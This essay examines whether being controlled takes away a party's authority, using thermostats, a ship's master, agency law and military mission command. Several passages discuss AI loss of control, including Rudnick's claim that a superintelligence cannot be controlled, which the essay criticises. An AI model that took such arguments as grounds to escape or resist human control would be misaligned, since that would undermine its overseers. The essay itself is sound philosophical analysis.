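# Does being controlled take away a party's authority?

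## What control and authority mean, and what is being asked

People use "control" and "authority" to describe who runs something. A haulage firm controls its drivers, and a pilot controls an aircraft. A judge has authority over the conduct of a trial, and a guardian over a child's schooling. Both ideas apply to anyone who answers to somebody else and still has decisions to make, including most employees, agents and officials.

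One argument holds that a party under control has no authority, because control by its nature assigns thinking and goal-setting to one party and execution to another. The controlled party only carries out what someone else has decided. No canonical text sets out this argument, which is reconstructed from several authors and called "the division argument" here. Its critics reply that a controller can delegate, that control can run in both directions or be exercised jointly, and that control and authority are different kinds of thing. Both sides rely heavily on what the two words mean, so a careless definition can decide the question in advance.

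### The control loop

A household thermostat is a simple example of control. Someone sets the dial to 20°C. This is the reference value, the state the thermostat is meant to maintain. A sensor measures the room's temperature as, say, 17°C. The thermostat compares the two, and engineers call the 3-degree difference the error. If the error is larger than some tolerance, the heater comes on. As the room warms, the sensor takes new readings and the error shrinks, until the heater goes off. If somebody then opens a window and the temperature falls, the thermostat doesn't need to detect the open window, because the lower reading is enough to restart the heater.

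This is a loop because the effect of each action shows up in the next reading. A heater on a timer that ran for an hour every morning, whatever the weather, would also warm the room, but it would leave it stuffy in May and cold in January.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, divide the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, with the comparison falling under decision-making. They add that a complete loop can still fail. A thermostat wired to a feeble heater will lose to a blizzard, and one that takes a reading once a year will hardly ever be right. The general principle, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called the law of requisite variety, is that a controller needs a range of responses wide enough for the range of disturbances it meets. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things.)

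A person chooses the 20 degrees, and Chin and colleagues conclude that the thermostat has no goals of its own to set. So the thermostat regulates the room, and the person controls the thermostat. (Some cyberneticians also read the loop in reverse, with the room controlling the thermostat.) The person's relation to the thermostat looks very much like what the division argument describes, since the person sets all the goals and the device only carries them out. A large part of the dispute is whether this is a fair model for cases where the controlled party is also a person.

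### Three definitions of control

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control as the ability of one thing, A, to drive another, B, into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. A driver controls a car because she can make it turn, stop or speed up as she likes. She doesn't need to be able to make it fly, since flying is not one of a car's normal states, but a jammed steering wheel would reduce her control. The definition concerns what A can do, so A may control B even while leaving B alone. It does not mention feedback, but Dennett thought that controllers depend on it. Dennett (2019) observed that all the control work of a drone pilot on the ground relies on feedback loops that give the pilot current information about what each push of the joystick has done.

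*Control*, a 1996 entry in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, defines a control system as a controller and a controlled part that act on each other. The controller may change the state of the controlled part in any way, including destroying it. The controlled part acts on the controller only by producing a perception in it, which represents how things stand. The controller compares this representation with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. The definition therefore includes a closed loop of influence, but the relation is asymmetric because the controlled part affects the controller only through information. The entry says that its definition is intentionally broad and covers systems that most writers would not call control.

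Chin and colleagues, writing about the fear of losing control to artificial intelligence, complain that writers on the subject seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which will happen anyway, or an honest lottery, which a person can win but not reliably. The definition doesn't include a controlled party. It includes an "entity", which sets goals, and a "system", which the entity uses to reach them, and the two may overlap or coincide. Chin and colleagues deliberately avoid the terms "controller" and "controlled" because they think these terms hide the act of setting goals and presuppose an asymmetry that may not exist.

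The person at the dial is in control under all three definitions, but the definitions differ on the thermostat. Principia Cybernetica Web allows a goal to be built into a device, so by its definition the thermostat controls the room. For Chin and colleagues, the thermostat is not in control because it does not set goals. Under Dennett's definition, the answer depends on whether a thermostat can want anything, or have something close enough to a want.

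The disagreement matters more when the controlled party is a person. If control means that one side holds the goal and the other supplies only information, the division argument nearly follows. But a system in the sense of Chin and colleagues may contain smaller entities that set goals of their own, so their definition leaves room for a controlled party that also decides things. Definitions from other fields also influence the answer. Chin and colleagues quote a military definition of control as "the authority exercised by a commander" over part of what subordinate organisations do, which makes control a kind of authority. They also quote a management definition on which managers ensure that the people they supervise implement the managers' strategies, which makes carrying out someone else's strategy part of being controlled.

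A working definition should not decide the question in this way. Here, control means setting the goals in some matter and being able to make another party's conduct reliably serve them. The goal-setting and the reliability come from Chin and colleagues, and the second party comes from the other two definitions. This definition leaves open whether the second party also sets goals.

"Reliably" is the least precise word in this definition. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher defined control more strictly in a 1969 article, which Winning (2019) draws on in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*. For Rescher, a controller can definitely make something happen (positive control) or definitely prevent it (negative control), while someone who can only make it more or less likely has influence. A casino controls a rigged roulette wheel if it can pick the number, but only influences the wheel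 if all it can do is shift the odds. Control can also be partial. Rescher imagined a pipe with two shut-off valves in a row and a person at each. Either person can stop the water alone, but both must open their valves for it to flow, so each has full negative control but only partial positive control.

Rescher's distinction between control and influence is probably too strict for relations between people. Chin and colleagues count a delivery company's bonus for meeting a target as one of the ways it controls its drivers. A bonus alone only makes the wanted conduct more likely, which is influence in Rescher's terms. But together with set routes, supervision and the power to dismiss, it may make the outcome dependable enough to count as control, and "reliably" has to cover such cases.

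Chin and colleagues report a more radical doubt from Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never command it. If that were right, nobody would control anybody, and the division argument would apply to no cases. But the alternatives Watson and Brezovec recommend, such as shaping the conditions under which others act, come close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control, so the disagreement seems to be largely about the word "control".

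### Authority

As a working definition, authority is the standing to settle a matter by one's own decision. For example, a purchasing officer with authority to sign contracts up to £50,000 settles whether her firm will buy a piece of equipment when she signs the contract. A colleague who talks her into signing influences her decision, but she is still the one who settles the matter.

The difficult term in the working definition is "standing", and philosophers disagree about its nature. On some accounts, authority is a fact about whose decisions others follow; on others, it is a right or a power to change what others ought to do, or a form of self-government. A hijacker whose orders a frightened crew obeys has authority on the first of these accounts but not, or not obviously, on the others. The working definition is neutral between them, but it does require that the party's own decision settle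 the matter, so giving advice or passing on somebody else's order does not count as authority.

### A ship, its owner and its autopilot

The owner of a cargo ship decides that it will go to Rotterdam. The master, or captain, decides on the route, including whether to pass north or south of a storm and how far to keep off a coast. The autopilot holds the heading that the master orders, say 050 degrees, using the same kind of loop as the thermostat. It compares the compass reading with 050 and moves the rudder to reduce the difference.

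The owner controls the master on the choice of port. The owner sets what the voyage is to achieve and can use pay, contract and the possibility of dismissal to make the master's conduct serve it. The master controls the autopilot on the heading, and does so more tightly than the owner controls the master, since a working autopilot holds whatever heading the master enters. The owner does not control the heading in any ordinary sense and will usually not know what it is. Choosing Rotterdam limits which headings make sense on a given day but does not determine which one the master enters.

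The route is a harder case. The master chooses it, so the master's decision seems to settle it, and that looks like authority. But the master chooses it to reach a port that somebody else picked, and a supporter of the division argument can say that choosing a route is just carrying out the owner's decision. Much also depends on whether the owner could dictate the route. If he could, he controls the route too, because control is an ability and does not have to be used.

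The autopilot raises the opposite puzzle. It sets the rudder's angle from second to second, but few people would say it has authority over the rudder, so something can evidently determine an outcome without having the standing to decide it.

Principia Cybernetica Web's account of asymmetry fits the owner and the master in the choice of port. If the master radios that a strike has closed Rotterdam, this information changes the owner's view of the situation, but the owner still decides on the port and may choose Antwerp. It is much less clear whether the account fits everything else the master does on the voyage.

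The delivery company in Chin and colleagues' example is a close parallel to the ship. The company sets the route, so its drivers have less to decide than the ship's master, but each driver still sets and achieves goals about driving the route, keeping to the schedule and handing over the right parcels. The truck's brakes and transmission also have functions, which the driver did not choose and can only use, check or report as faulty. The company controls its drivers through constraints and incentives rather than steering them from moment to moment, and Chin and colleagues remark that more direct intervention might violate the drivers' own capacity to set goals. In their example, then, a controlled party is itself in control of something. The example does not establish that this party has authority, which Chin and colleagues do not discuss, because a driver can set goals without having the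 standing to settle any question by his decision.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

According to the division argument, the controlled party necessarily has no authority. This claim can mean two things.

*The strong claim:* necessarily, if A controls B over some matter, B has no authority over any matter.

*The weak claim:* necessarily, if A controls B over some matter, B has no authority over that same matter.

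The word "necessarily" makes each claim apply to every possible case, including cases nobody has ever encountered. Examples of assembly-line workers who only do as they are told cannot establish either claim, however many there are, because the critics agree that control often goes with a lack of authority. A single sound counterexample would defeat either claim, even if it were rare or imaginary. In a sound counterexample, A must really control B, in a sense the argument's supporters would accept, and B must really have authority, which is more than being busy, skilled or hard to replace.

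The strong claim entails the weak one, since "any matter" includes the matter under control, so a counterexample to the weak claim would refute both. The weak claim may survive a counterexample to the strong one. For example, if the master has authority over the route and the owner controls him only with respect to the port, the strong claim is false, but the weak claim has not been tested.

Taken literally, the strong claim faces an even earlier objection, because the owner's choice of Rotterdam does not affect the master's authority over his own house or his children's upbringing. A supporter would presumably limit the claim to the undertaking in which the control takes place, here the voyage, and that version is worth considering.

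The implications of the weak claim depend on how finely one divides up matters. If the matter is "the voyage", which the owner controls and which includes the route, the weak claim implies that the master has no authority over the route. This doesn't follow if port, route and heading are three separate matters. Supporters and critics can easily have different matters in mind, so they need to name the matter before asking who has authority over it.

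The weak claim is not true by definition, even once the matter is named. It can look that way because, if the owner's goal governs the route, it seems that the master's own decision cannot settle it. But an owner who can dictate the route, and has not done so in twenty years, still has control over it in the sense defined above, and the master's decision settled the route on every voyage in that time. The two definitions leave open whether the master had authority over the route all along or only the owner's permission to choose it.

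## The argument that control leaves the controlled party only execution

Supporters of the division argument have an answer to the question about the route. If the owner really controls the route, they hold, the master never had authority over it, however many voyages he planned, because his planning only carried out what the owner wanted. The strongest case for this answer doesn't depend on how owners usually behave. It rests on what control and authority are:

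1. To control a party over a matter is to have one's own goal settle that matter.
2. To have authority over a matter is to have one's own decision settle it.
3. Two parties' decisions cannot both settle the same matter.
4. So a party that is under control over a matter has no authority over it.

Under the working definition, control is an ability that a controller may leave unused. The premise about control is slightly stronger, because it requires that the controller's goal actually governs what happens. It is also about goals, while the premise about conflict is about decisions. A supporter of the argument can connect the two by saying that setting a goal for somebody else means deciding what they will achieve.

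The premise that two decisions cannot both settle a matter is more plausible than it may look, because settling a question leaves nothing about it open. If the owner has decided on Rotterdam and the decision stands, nothing about the port remains for the master to decide. The master may prefer Rotterdam too, and then both have, in a sense, chosen it. But if the ship would have gone there whatever the master preferred, the owner's decision settled the port. Some matters need two decisions, such as a payment that requires two signatures. These cases are consistent with the premise, because only the two decisions together settle that the payment goes ahead.

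These premises seem to leave the controlled party with so little because deciding what to do and doing it look like separate jobs. On this view, once the controller has made the decisions, the other party only carries them out and decides nothing itself. The idea that thinking and execution are separate is much older than the argument.

### Slaves, subjects and servos

Aristotle, in *Politics* (Benjamin Jowett's translation, in a 1999 edition), held that whoever can foresee with the mind is by nature a master, and whoever can only carry out that foresight with the body is by nature a slave. He wrote that a ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument, the rudder, and a living one, the look-out man. He considered a slave a living possession of the same sort, or "an animated instrument" in W. Ellis's translation. In his account, the master needs to know only how to order what the slave must know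 how to execute. Aristotle thought little even of the master's knowledge, and remarked that men who could afford it left the household to stewards and spent their time on philosophy or politics.

Aristotle argues that natural slaves ought to live under a master because of a supposed defect of mind, since they can follow reasoning but have no reason of their own. The division argument goes the other way, inferring that someone has no authority from the fact that he is under control. Aristotle knew that being a slave did not prove the defect, because armies enslaved prisoners of every rank, and he accepted that some people were slaves only by law. He also insisted that a master's rule over slaves differs in kind from constitutional rule, which is a government of free and equal people. There are no natural slaves, and without them his account rests on ownership, so that the slave has no say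 because he belongs wholly to his master. An employee or an agent does not belong to anyone in this way.

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political theorist Hannah Arendt blamed Plato for the division between those who command and those who execute. On her reading, the Greeks before Plato thought of action as having two stages, in which one person began something and others joined in to finish it. Plato turned the beginner into a ruler who knows what to do and gives orders, and the others into people who carry out the orders without needing that knowledge. Arendt objected that this treats politics as a craft, in which the maker has a finished design before the work begins. If she is right about the history, people led one another for a long time without thinking of leadership in this way, which is some evidence that the idea of leading does not include the division. A supporter of the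 argument can reply that the division belongs to control, which is different from leading.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, protested in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) against organisations in which information comes only from above. The people at the bottom become "effectors", parts that act on signals from elsewhere, as a muscle does. Frederick Taylor's factory methods had already put a similar division into practice by moving planning from workers to managers. Wiener's protest would have little point if control always required treating people this way. Such control is also poor by the standards of cybernetics, because a controller that gets no feedback cannot correct its errors.

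Control engineers still use words that come from servitude. Dennis Bernstein, editor-in-chief of IEEE Control Systems Magazine, complained about this in his 2005 editorial *Beyond the Dark Side*. He pointed out that the "servo" in "servomechanism" literally means "slave", and that people usually think of control as the controller imposing its will on the freedom of the controlled. He thought this idea was mistaken even for machines, because a working controller has to respect the limits of what it controls, and technicians often end up serving the equipment. Some spacecraft need watching around the clock, and sophisticated fighter aircraft need hours of maintenance after every flight. He proposed that engineers say "cooperative system" instead of "control system".

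The maintenance crews are good evidence that a controller depends on what it controls. They don't show that the aircraft has any authority, since an aircraft sets no goals and an air force can scrap it if it becomes too expensive to keep. The origin of the word "servo" doesn't prove that a controlled party lacks authority either, because it only reflects a comparison that somebody once found natural.

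Of these writers, only Aristotle approved of the division. Arendt, Wiener and Bernstein described it to object to it. None of the four argued that it must be present wherever one party controls another, so any support for that claim has to come from the argument's premises.

### Testing the argument on the ship

The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Suppose the owner controls the master over the choice of port, and the master also has authority over that choice. Then the owner's goal settles the port, because that is what control is, and the master's decision settles it, because that is what authority is. But they cannot both settle it, so the owner's control and the master's authority cannot coexist. The same reasoning applies to any matter.

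What it establishes is the weak claim. Write C(m) for "the owner controls the master over matter m" and A(m) for "the master has authority over matter m". The weak claim is then:

- for every matter m, if C(m), then not A(m).

The strong claim is:

- if C(m) for some matter m, then not A(n) for any matter n.

The strong claim includes a second letter, n, because it extends the conclusion from one matter to all the others. None of the premises supports this step. If the contract gives the owner control over the port and leaves the route entirely to the master, the two parties never settle the same matter. Every premise is then true, but the strong claim is false because the master still decides the route.

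The slip from "no authority over this matter" to "no authority" is easy to miss because both are true in the most familiar examples of total subjection. Aristotle's slave has no say about his work and hardly any about anything else, but he lacks that wider say because his master owns him, and ownership covers everything. Arendt thought the main difference between slave labour and modern free labour was that the modern labourer is also a citizen, with a place in political life.

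Even within a single undertaking such as the voyage, a supporter of the argument who denies that the master has authority over the route needs a further premise, such as "whoever settles an end also settles the means to it". The owner's choice of Rotterdam would then settle the route too, and the master would only execute it.

The further premise is false, because an order can leave open how it is carried out. Two ship's masters ordered to sail to Rotterdam can both obey while one passes north of a storm and the other passes south. In Chin and colleagues' terms, control exists at different levels, with lower-level goals serving higher-level ones, and a party can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. A ship's owner, for example, can get the ship to Rotterdam without controlling its route.

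Sometimes controlling the means makes the end harder to reach. In *A new control problem*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy about a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order immediately. If a passenger on a motorway tells it to stop, it stops in traffic and may cause a crash. The passenger wants to arrive safely, and would be more likely to without this control over the brakes.

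A supporter can reply that the end includes more than the destination. Owners want the ship to reach Rotterdam safely, on time and at the lowest cost. On a given day only one route may satisfy all of that, and then the owner's goal seems to settle the route. But somebody still has to judge which route it is, and the owner's order doesn't contain that judgement. There is real disagreement about whether making it counts as deciding something or only as skilled execution. A premise about ends and means cannot resolve that disagreement, because it concerns what thinking and execution are.

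### How complete the control has to be

The argument also holds only if the controller's goal settles what is to be done, and ordinary control often falls short of that. Nyholm lists five aspects of control: whether a thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions; how well one understands it; whether one can monitor it; how precisely and how often one can intervene; and whether one can change or stop it. A person who has all of these in full, across the widest range of circumstances, has maximum control. Usually people have some of them to some degree, and different people have different ones.

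A shipowner's control over the route is limited even if the contract lets him dictate it. He can order the ship's master to follow a course, expect him to obey, and dismiss him afterwards. But he may not understand the weather charts, he sees only the reports that the ship sends, and at three in the morning he is asleep. If the master alters course at that hour, the owner's goal has not directly settled that change. The argument's supporter can best reply that the owner could have settled it, had he been awake and interested. But that changes the premise from "the controller's goal settles the matter" to "the controller's goal would settle the matter if he chose to intervene". The new premise leaves open that the master's decision settled the matter this time.

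A supporter could avoid the problem by defining control more strictly. The debate about artificial intelligence includes an extreme example of such a definition. In *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) argued that humans could never control a superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many fields, because such minds are uncontrollable "by definition". The proof first assumes that humans do control one, which means that at least one human can limit what it does. But whoever limits a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. Some human would then be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts its definition.

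This conclusion needs a premise beyond the definition of superintelligence, which describes how capable the machine is and leaves open who can limit it. The premise is that limiting a superintelligence takes equal intelligence. Rudnick concedes that no such rule holds for minds in general. The parasitic fungus *Ophiocordyceps* is less intelligent than the ant it infects, yet it makes the ant bite down on a leaf high in a tree. The case for treating superintelligence differently rests largely on a comparison with chess, in which nobody can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game without being at least as good at chess. This analogy may be a reason to expect trouble from very capable machines, but the premise does not follow from any definition.

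Rudnick uses a second definition to answer two objections. Humans might give a machine a goal while it was no more intelligent than they were, and the machine might keep that goal as it improved. Or a superintelligence might agree to a limit. In either case, the less intelligent party would have limited the more intelligent one. Rudnick answers that this would not be "significant" control, which requires a limit that would not exist without human intervention and that lasts as long as the machine does. If the machine observes a limit only because it wants to or has consented, the limit fails this test, because the machine's wants might change or it might withdraw its consent, so nobody can know that the limit will last.

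The argument depends mostly on this definition of significant control, which is too weak as it stands. The conclusion is supposed to hold in every possible world, but in some possible world a machine keeps the goal its makers gave it until it stops running. The limit in that world lasts as long as the machine does, whether or not anybody could have known beforehand that it would. To exclude this case, Rudnick needs significant control to include a guarantee that does not depend on the machine's own motives.

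Few controllers of people have such a guarantee. The master could resign mid-voyage or ignore his orders, so by this standard the owner does not control even his choice of port. Employers would not control their employees, or generals their soldiers. Under this standard, the division argument's premise about control would be safe, but the argument would apply to almost nobody. Rudnick does not discuss authority, and a machine would not gain any by being uncontrollable, just as an escaped prisoner has no authority over the prison.

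The American novelist William Burroughs doubted whether complete control is control at all. In a 1970s column for the magazine *Crawdaddy* on "the limits of control", he imagined a system that implants electrodes in the brains of all future workers at birth. The workers cannot even think of rebelling, and they carry out their tasks when the rulers press buttons, so no police force is needed. Burroughs held that these rulers no longer control the workers but merely use them, as anyone might use a tape recorder. Control, he wrote, needs opposition or acquiescence, so there must be someone who could resist or go along.

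This is wrong as a claim about English, since people naturally talk of controlling cars and thermostats, but it is harder to dismiss as a claim about controlling people, and it causes trouble for the division argument. That argument's premise that the controller's goal settles everything is more secure the more complete the control is. But control complete enough to remove the worker's will leaves nobody who could have or lack authority. If the worker still has a will, control is partial, and the controller's goal may not settle everything.

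But Burroughs's point doesn't establish that partly controlled people have authority. He also describes a lifeboat in which two armed men hand out the food and water, keep most of it for themselves, and force the other eight to row. The rowers have wills of their own and could refuse to row or take the guns, but until they do, they have no say over the rations. Being able to resist is different from having the standing to decide, and if the rowers stopped rowing, the two men would still deny them that standing.

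### What there is to strip away

The claim that control takes away a party's authority is stronger than the argument's conclusion. The premises show at most that a party can't be controlled in a matter and also have authority over it. They don't show that the controlled party lost authority, because a party can lose only what it had, or would have had if the controller had left it alone.

A thermostat has no authority over the temperature of a room. It would still have none if everyone in the house gave up control of it, so control cannot be why it lacks authority. The same is true of a ship's autopilot, which has no authority over the rudder. A deckhand differs because he is a person and could choose a route. But choosing the route was never his job, and it would not become his job if the owner stopped giving orders, so control has not taken any authority from him either.

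The master might be stripped of authority. Suppose that his contract leaves the route to him for twenty years, and that a new contract then requires him to follow the owner's instructions about every storm. When the first such instruction arrives, he loses the authority he had over the route. "Strips" is the right word here, and the division argument explains why, since the owner's decision now settles what the master's used to. A supporter of the argument needs cases like this one. The thermostat and the servomechanism make the division between thinking and execution vivid because the device never did any thinking, but for the same reason they are no evidence that control removes authority from a party capable of having it.

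The question of what a controlled thing has to lose also comes up in the ethics of robots. Nyholm asks when complete control over robots and AI is unambiguously good. People generally admire self-control, which some philosophers value for its own sake, but condemn complete control over another person, of which slavery is the extreme form. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons. But he thinks a robot that looks and behaves like a human being, such as the android Erica, can represent a person, and that wanting complete control over it would then symbolise something deeply wrong. Yet giving up control could be unsafe. He calls this a dilemma and advises against building humanlike robots without a very strong reason.

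On this account, nobody wrongs the robot. The objection is to what the control expresses about people, and it would apply even to a robot that had no mind and nothing to lose. So even if Nyholm is right that complete control over such a robot is distasteful, it doesn't follow that the control deprives the robot of authority. Complete control over a person would deprive her of authority, because she could otherwise have made her own decisions.

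In a reply to Nyholm that Chin and colleagues mention, Vacek (2023) suggested that people should want considerable but limited control over AI. Vacek also denied that control over another human being is wrong by default. The head of a research project is supposed to make sure that the team works on the project and meets its goals, and would be doing the job badly if they exercised no control over the team. But the role that justifies this control also limits it. An employer may check that an employee is doing the work correctly, but should not interfere with her religion or how she spends her weekends. Where control is limited in this way, the division argument can show that the employee lacks authority over matters within those limits, provided that the employer's goal settles those matters.

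## The reply that control can delegate authority

An employer who could dictate every detail of a job will often leave some decisions to the employee. Critics of the division argument think such delegation is enough to answer it. They also think some people have authority only because someone controls them. A company's sales agent, for example, can commit the company to a contract because she works for it and answers to it. If a stranger signed the same contract in the company's name, the company would normally owe nothing.

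### Agents and principals

The sales agent's position has a large body of law behind it. In the United States most of this law comes from court decisions, which the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises in "restatements". These are not statutes, but judges often follow them. The *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as somebody who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and "subject to the principal's control". Both must agree to the arrangement. The agent owes the principal loyalty and must obey his lawful instructions about her work for him.

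She can also have authority. She has *actual authority* if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that he wants her to act that way. She has *apparent authority* if an outsider reasonably believes that the principal has authorised her, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. Either kind lets her change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract that commits him to pay.

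Actual authority extends beyond the principal's explicit instructions to whatever is necessary or incidental to his objectives. *Agency* (2025), a US teaching text, gives the example of an agent driving a package across the country, who may buy petrol on the principal's behalf although he never mentioned it. In a 2018 case from the same text, however, the court held that a lawyer whose job was tax and estate planning had acted without authority in signing an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form.

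A principal's control can include the right to dictate the means of the work as well as its goal, though a supporter of the division argument might suspect that "control" means very little here, perhaps only picking the goal. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, describes an agent as subject to the other person's control, or right to control, over "the manner and means" of the work.

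Courts have also held that limiting someone's choices in advance is not the kind of control that agency requires. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, discusses a case against the travel site Priceline, whose customers named their dates, an area, a hotel standard and a price. Priceline then picked the hotel and kept any difference between the customer's bid and the rate it paid. Customers sued, arguing that Priceline was their agent and so could not secretly profit in this way. They lost, mainly because they could not give Priceline further instructions after placing a bid, as a principal can with an agent. Lawyers call this power interim control.

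DeMott, the Reporter for the restatement, regards control as essential to agency. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the US Supreme Court treated a lack of control as one reason that a group of campaigners could not speak for a state. California's voters had approved a ban on same-sex marriage, a federal court had struck it down, and the state's officials declined to defend it. The campaigners behind the ban tried to appeal. Since they had no personal stake in the outcome, they claimed to be acting as the state's agents. The Court rejected this claim because they "answer to no one" and decided for themselves which arguments to make. They also owed the people of California no duty of loyalty.

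This is good evidence for the critics, since an agent's authority in such cases depends on her being under control. The law puts some powers that don't depend on control in a separate category. For example, a lender may hold a power over a borrower's property as security for a debt. The lender holds it for its own benefit, and the borrower generally can't revoke it. The American Law Institute distinguishes this power from an agent's actual authority.

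Control doesn't create the authority by itself, though. A prison controls its inmates without giving any of them the power to sign its contracts. An agent's actual authority comes from the principal's assent to their relationship, and control is part of that relationship.

### Buying an oven

Suppose a restaurant owner sends a buyer to get an oven and tells her to spend at most $10,000. She finds three suitable ovens and signs a contract for one at $9,000. She has actual authority, so the owner has to pay. He set the goal and the budget, but she chose which oven he bought, and he may not have known it existed.

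Now suppose that she signs for one at $12,000 instead. She has no actual authority to do this, because she can't reasonably believe that he wants her to spend so much. But he may still have to pay, depending on his dealings with the supplier:

- If he had phoned the supplier to say that she was coming to buy an oven for him, without mentioning the limit, and $12,000 is a normal price, the contract binds him. The supplier reasonably believed that she could agree to that price, and the belief came from his call.
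- If he had done nothing to suggest that she was his agent, and the supplier had only her word for it, the contract does not bind him. An agent cannot give herself apparent authority.
- If the supplier knew about the limit, the contract does not bind him either, because it was not reasonable to believe that she could exceed it.
- If he learns what she has done and decides to keep the oven anyway, he ratifies the contract, which then binds him as if he had authorised it.

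The Texas Board of Law Examiners' *Question MEE 4* (2022), from the licensing exam for lawyers, describes a nearly identical case. A man opening a pizza parlour tells his sister that an oven should cost no more than $12,000, and phones the supplier to say that she is coming. She signs for one at $15,000. The board published three candidates' answers, and all three conclude that the phone call obliges the brother to pay. The answers are not legal rulings, and they disagree about whether the sister had actual authority. Two candidates thought she had none. The third thought that "should not cost more" was too vague to count as a limit, so she could reasonably believe her brother would accept the higher price.

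Courts reached similar results long before the restatement. In one case, a principal refused to pay for plants his agent had bought because the bill exceeded a supposed $100 limit. The Indiana Court of Appeals (1923) treated this as a breach of private instructions by an agent who had authority to buy plants. It held that a principal is liable for an act within the general scope of his agent's authority, even if he had forbidden the act. A statute reproduced on lawx.in applies the same idea to a sale. If an owner consigns goods to an agent with orders not to sell below a fixed price, and the agent sells for less to a buyer who doesn't know about the orders, the sale binds the owner.

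These rules exist mostly to protect outsiders. The supplier can't know what the owner told the buyer in private, and the owner chose to do business through her. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, argues that agency law lets people act through agents but makes sure they don't escape the consequences of their choices by doing so. On this explanation, the $12,000 contract reflects the owner's responsibility more than the buyer's standing. Singapore Law Watch's *Ch 15 Law of Agency* describes apparent authority as not real, although it can bind the principal. The buyer had the power to commit the owner to $12,000, but she breached her duty to stay within her actual authority by using it.

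So the $12,000 oven is weak evidence that control can delegate authority, and the $9,000 oven is a better example for critics to use. In that case, the buyer did what the owner had empowered her to do, and her choice still decided something he had left open.

Her decision can even bind the owner against his will. Suppose he changes his mind at noon and sends her a message to buy nothing, but she signs for the $9,000 oven at one o'clock, before she has seen the message. A revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it, so he owes the $9,000 for an oven he no longer wants. DeMott writes that a principal's consent continues to "lurk" in the background and can bind him to contracts he would by then prefer to avoid.

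### The master's decisions about safety

The ship's master is also an agent in many of his dealings, and he may have authority over the route only as long as the owner allows it. His position is stronger on questions of safety. Regulation 34-1 in chapter V of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, as quoted by shipinspection.eu, forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company or "any other person" to prevent or restrict the master from "taking or executing any decision" that, in his professional judgment, is necessary for safety of life and protection of the marine environment.

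The regulation protects both making a decision and carrying it out, so the master gets both of the jobs that the division argument assigns to different people. It also makes the master's professional judgement the test, so an owner can't interfere merely because he thinks the storm is less serious than the master does.

In 1995, governments adopted an earlier version, which was about safe navigation. Britain implemented it through the Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions' *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (1997), which did not change the powers of pilots and harbour masters, so a master who could defy his employer about a storm might still have to obey the harbour master.

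Section 5.2 of the International Safety Management Code, which SOLAS makes compulsory for most large commercial ships, requires the company to establish in its safety management system that the master has "overriding authority", and the responsibility, to make decisions about safety and pollution prevention and to ask the company for any help needed. *Master's discretion* (2024), a web page of notes for ships' officers, distinguishes this overriding authority from the master's discretion under SOLAS. SOLAS forbids others to interfere with that discretion, while the code makes the company declare the master's authority in its own documents. This declaration resembles delegation, except that the company is not free to omit it.

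### Orders that state a purpose

Armies control people more completely than most employers do, and a soldier who disobeys a lawful order can go to prison. Yet US Army doctrine calls for a great deal of delegation. ADP 6-0, *Mission Command* (2019), defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment, and authority as a power to judge, act or command. It defines control as the regulation of forces and their functions to accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent, meaning the purpose of the operation and the situation it should produce. Chin and colleagues quote a different military definition, in which control is itself a kind of authority.

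"Mission command" is the Army's name for an approach in which commanders explain their intent and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it, as far as the situation allows. Suppose a battalion commander orders a captain to hold a bridge until dawn so that other units can withdraw safely. During the night the captain learns that the enemy is crossing at a ford two miles upstream, and his radio is dead. If he keeps all his troops at the bridge, he will follow the order but fail to protect the withdrawal. Under mission command, he is expected to use his initiative within the commander's intent, so he may send half the company to the ford.

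The captain can therefore choose how to carry out his assigned task, and can also change the task when it no longer serves its purpose. The commander remains responsible for the operation and can issue new orders once the radio works. Doctrine describes how an army wants its officers to behave but doesn't prove that they do, and a captain whose superior watches every move by drone may have much less discretion. But a single counterexample would be enough to refute the general claim that being controlled takes away a party's authority, and a captain with a dead radio could be one.

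### Criteria, goals and a car that stops at the gym

"Delegate" can mean several different things. A controller can delegate a *criterion*, which is a standard for the other party to apply. Setting a thermostat to 20°C does this, and so does telling a clerk to reject every application that arrives after Friday. The clerk could have made a more complicated decision, but here she only has to check dates. Delegating a *goal*, as in the captain's case, means giving the other party an outcome to bring about. A goal is also a criterion, since it distinguishes success from failure, but it only makes sense for someone who can pursue the outcome in different ways as circumstances change.

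Delegating a criterion gives the critics little support, because the clerk may have nothing left to decide. Delegating a goal gives them more, but less than the phrase suggests, because the commander chose the goal of protecting the withdrawal and gave the captain the job of pursuing it. A supporter of the division argument can accept all of this and say that the controller still sets the goals.

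Controllers can also let somebody else choose the goal. A ship's owner might tell the master to carry any cargo to any port he likes, so long as the ship makes money. The master now picks the port, which was the owner's goal in the original example. Someone who holds that controlled parties decide only means could reply that the port is now only a means to profit. But then nearly anything can count as a means, as long as somebody has a more general goal above it, so a party that decides only means could still decide a great deal.

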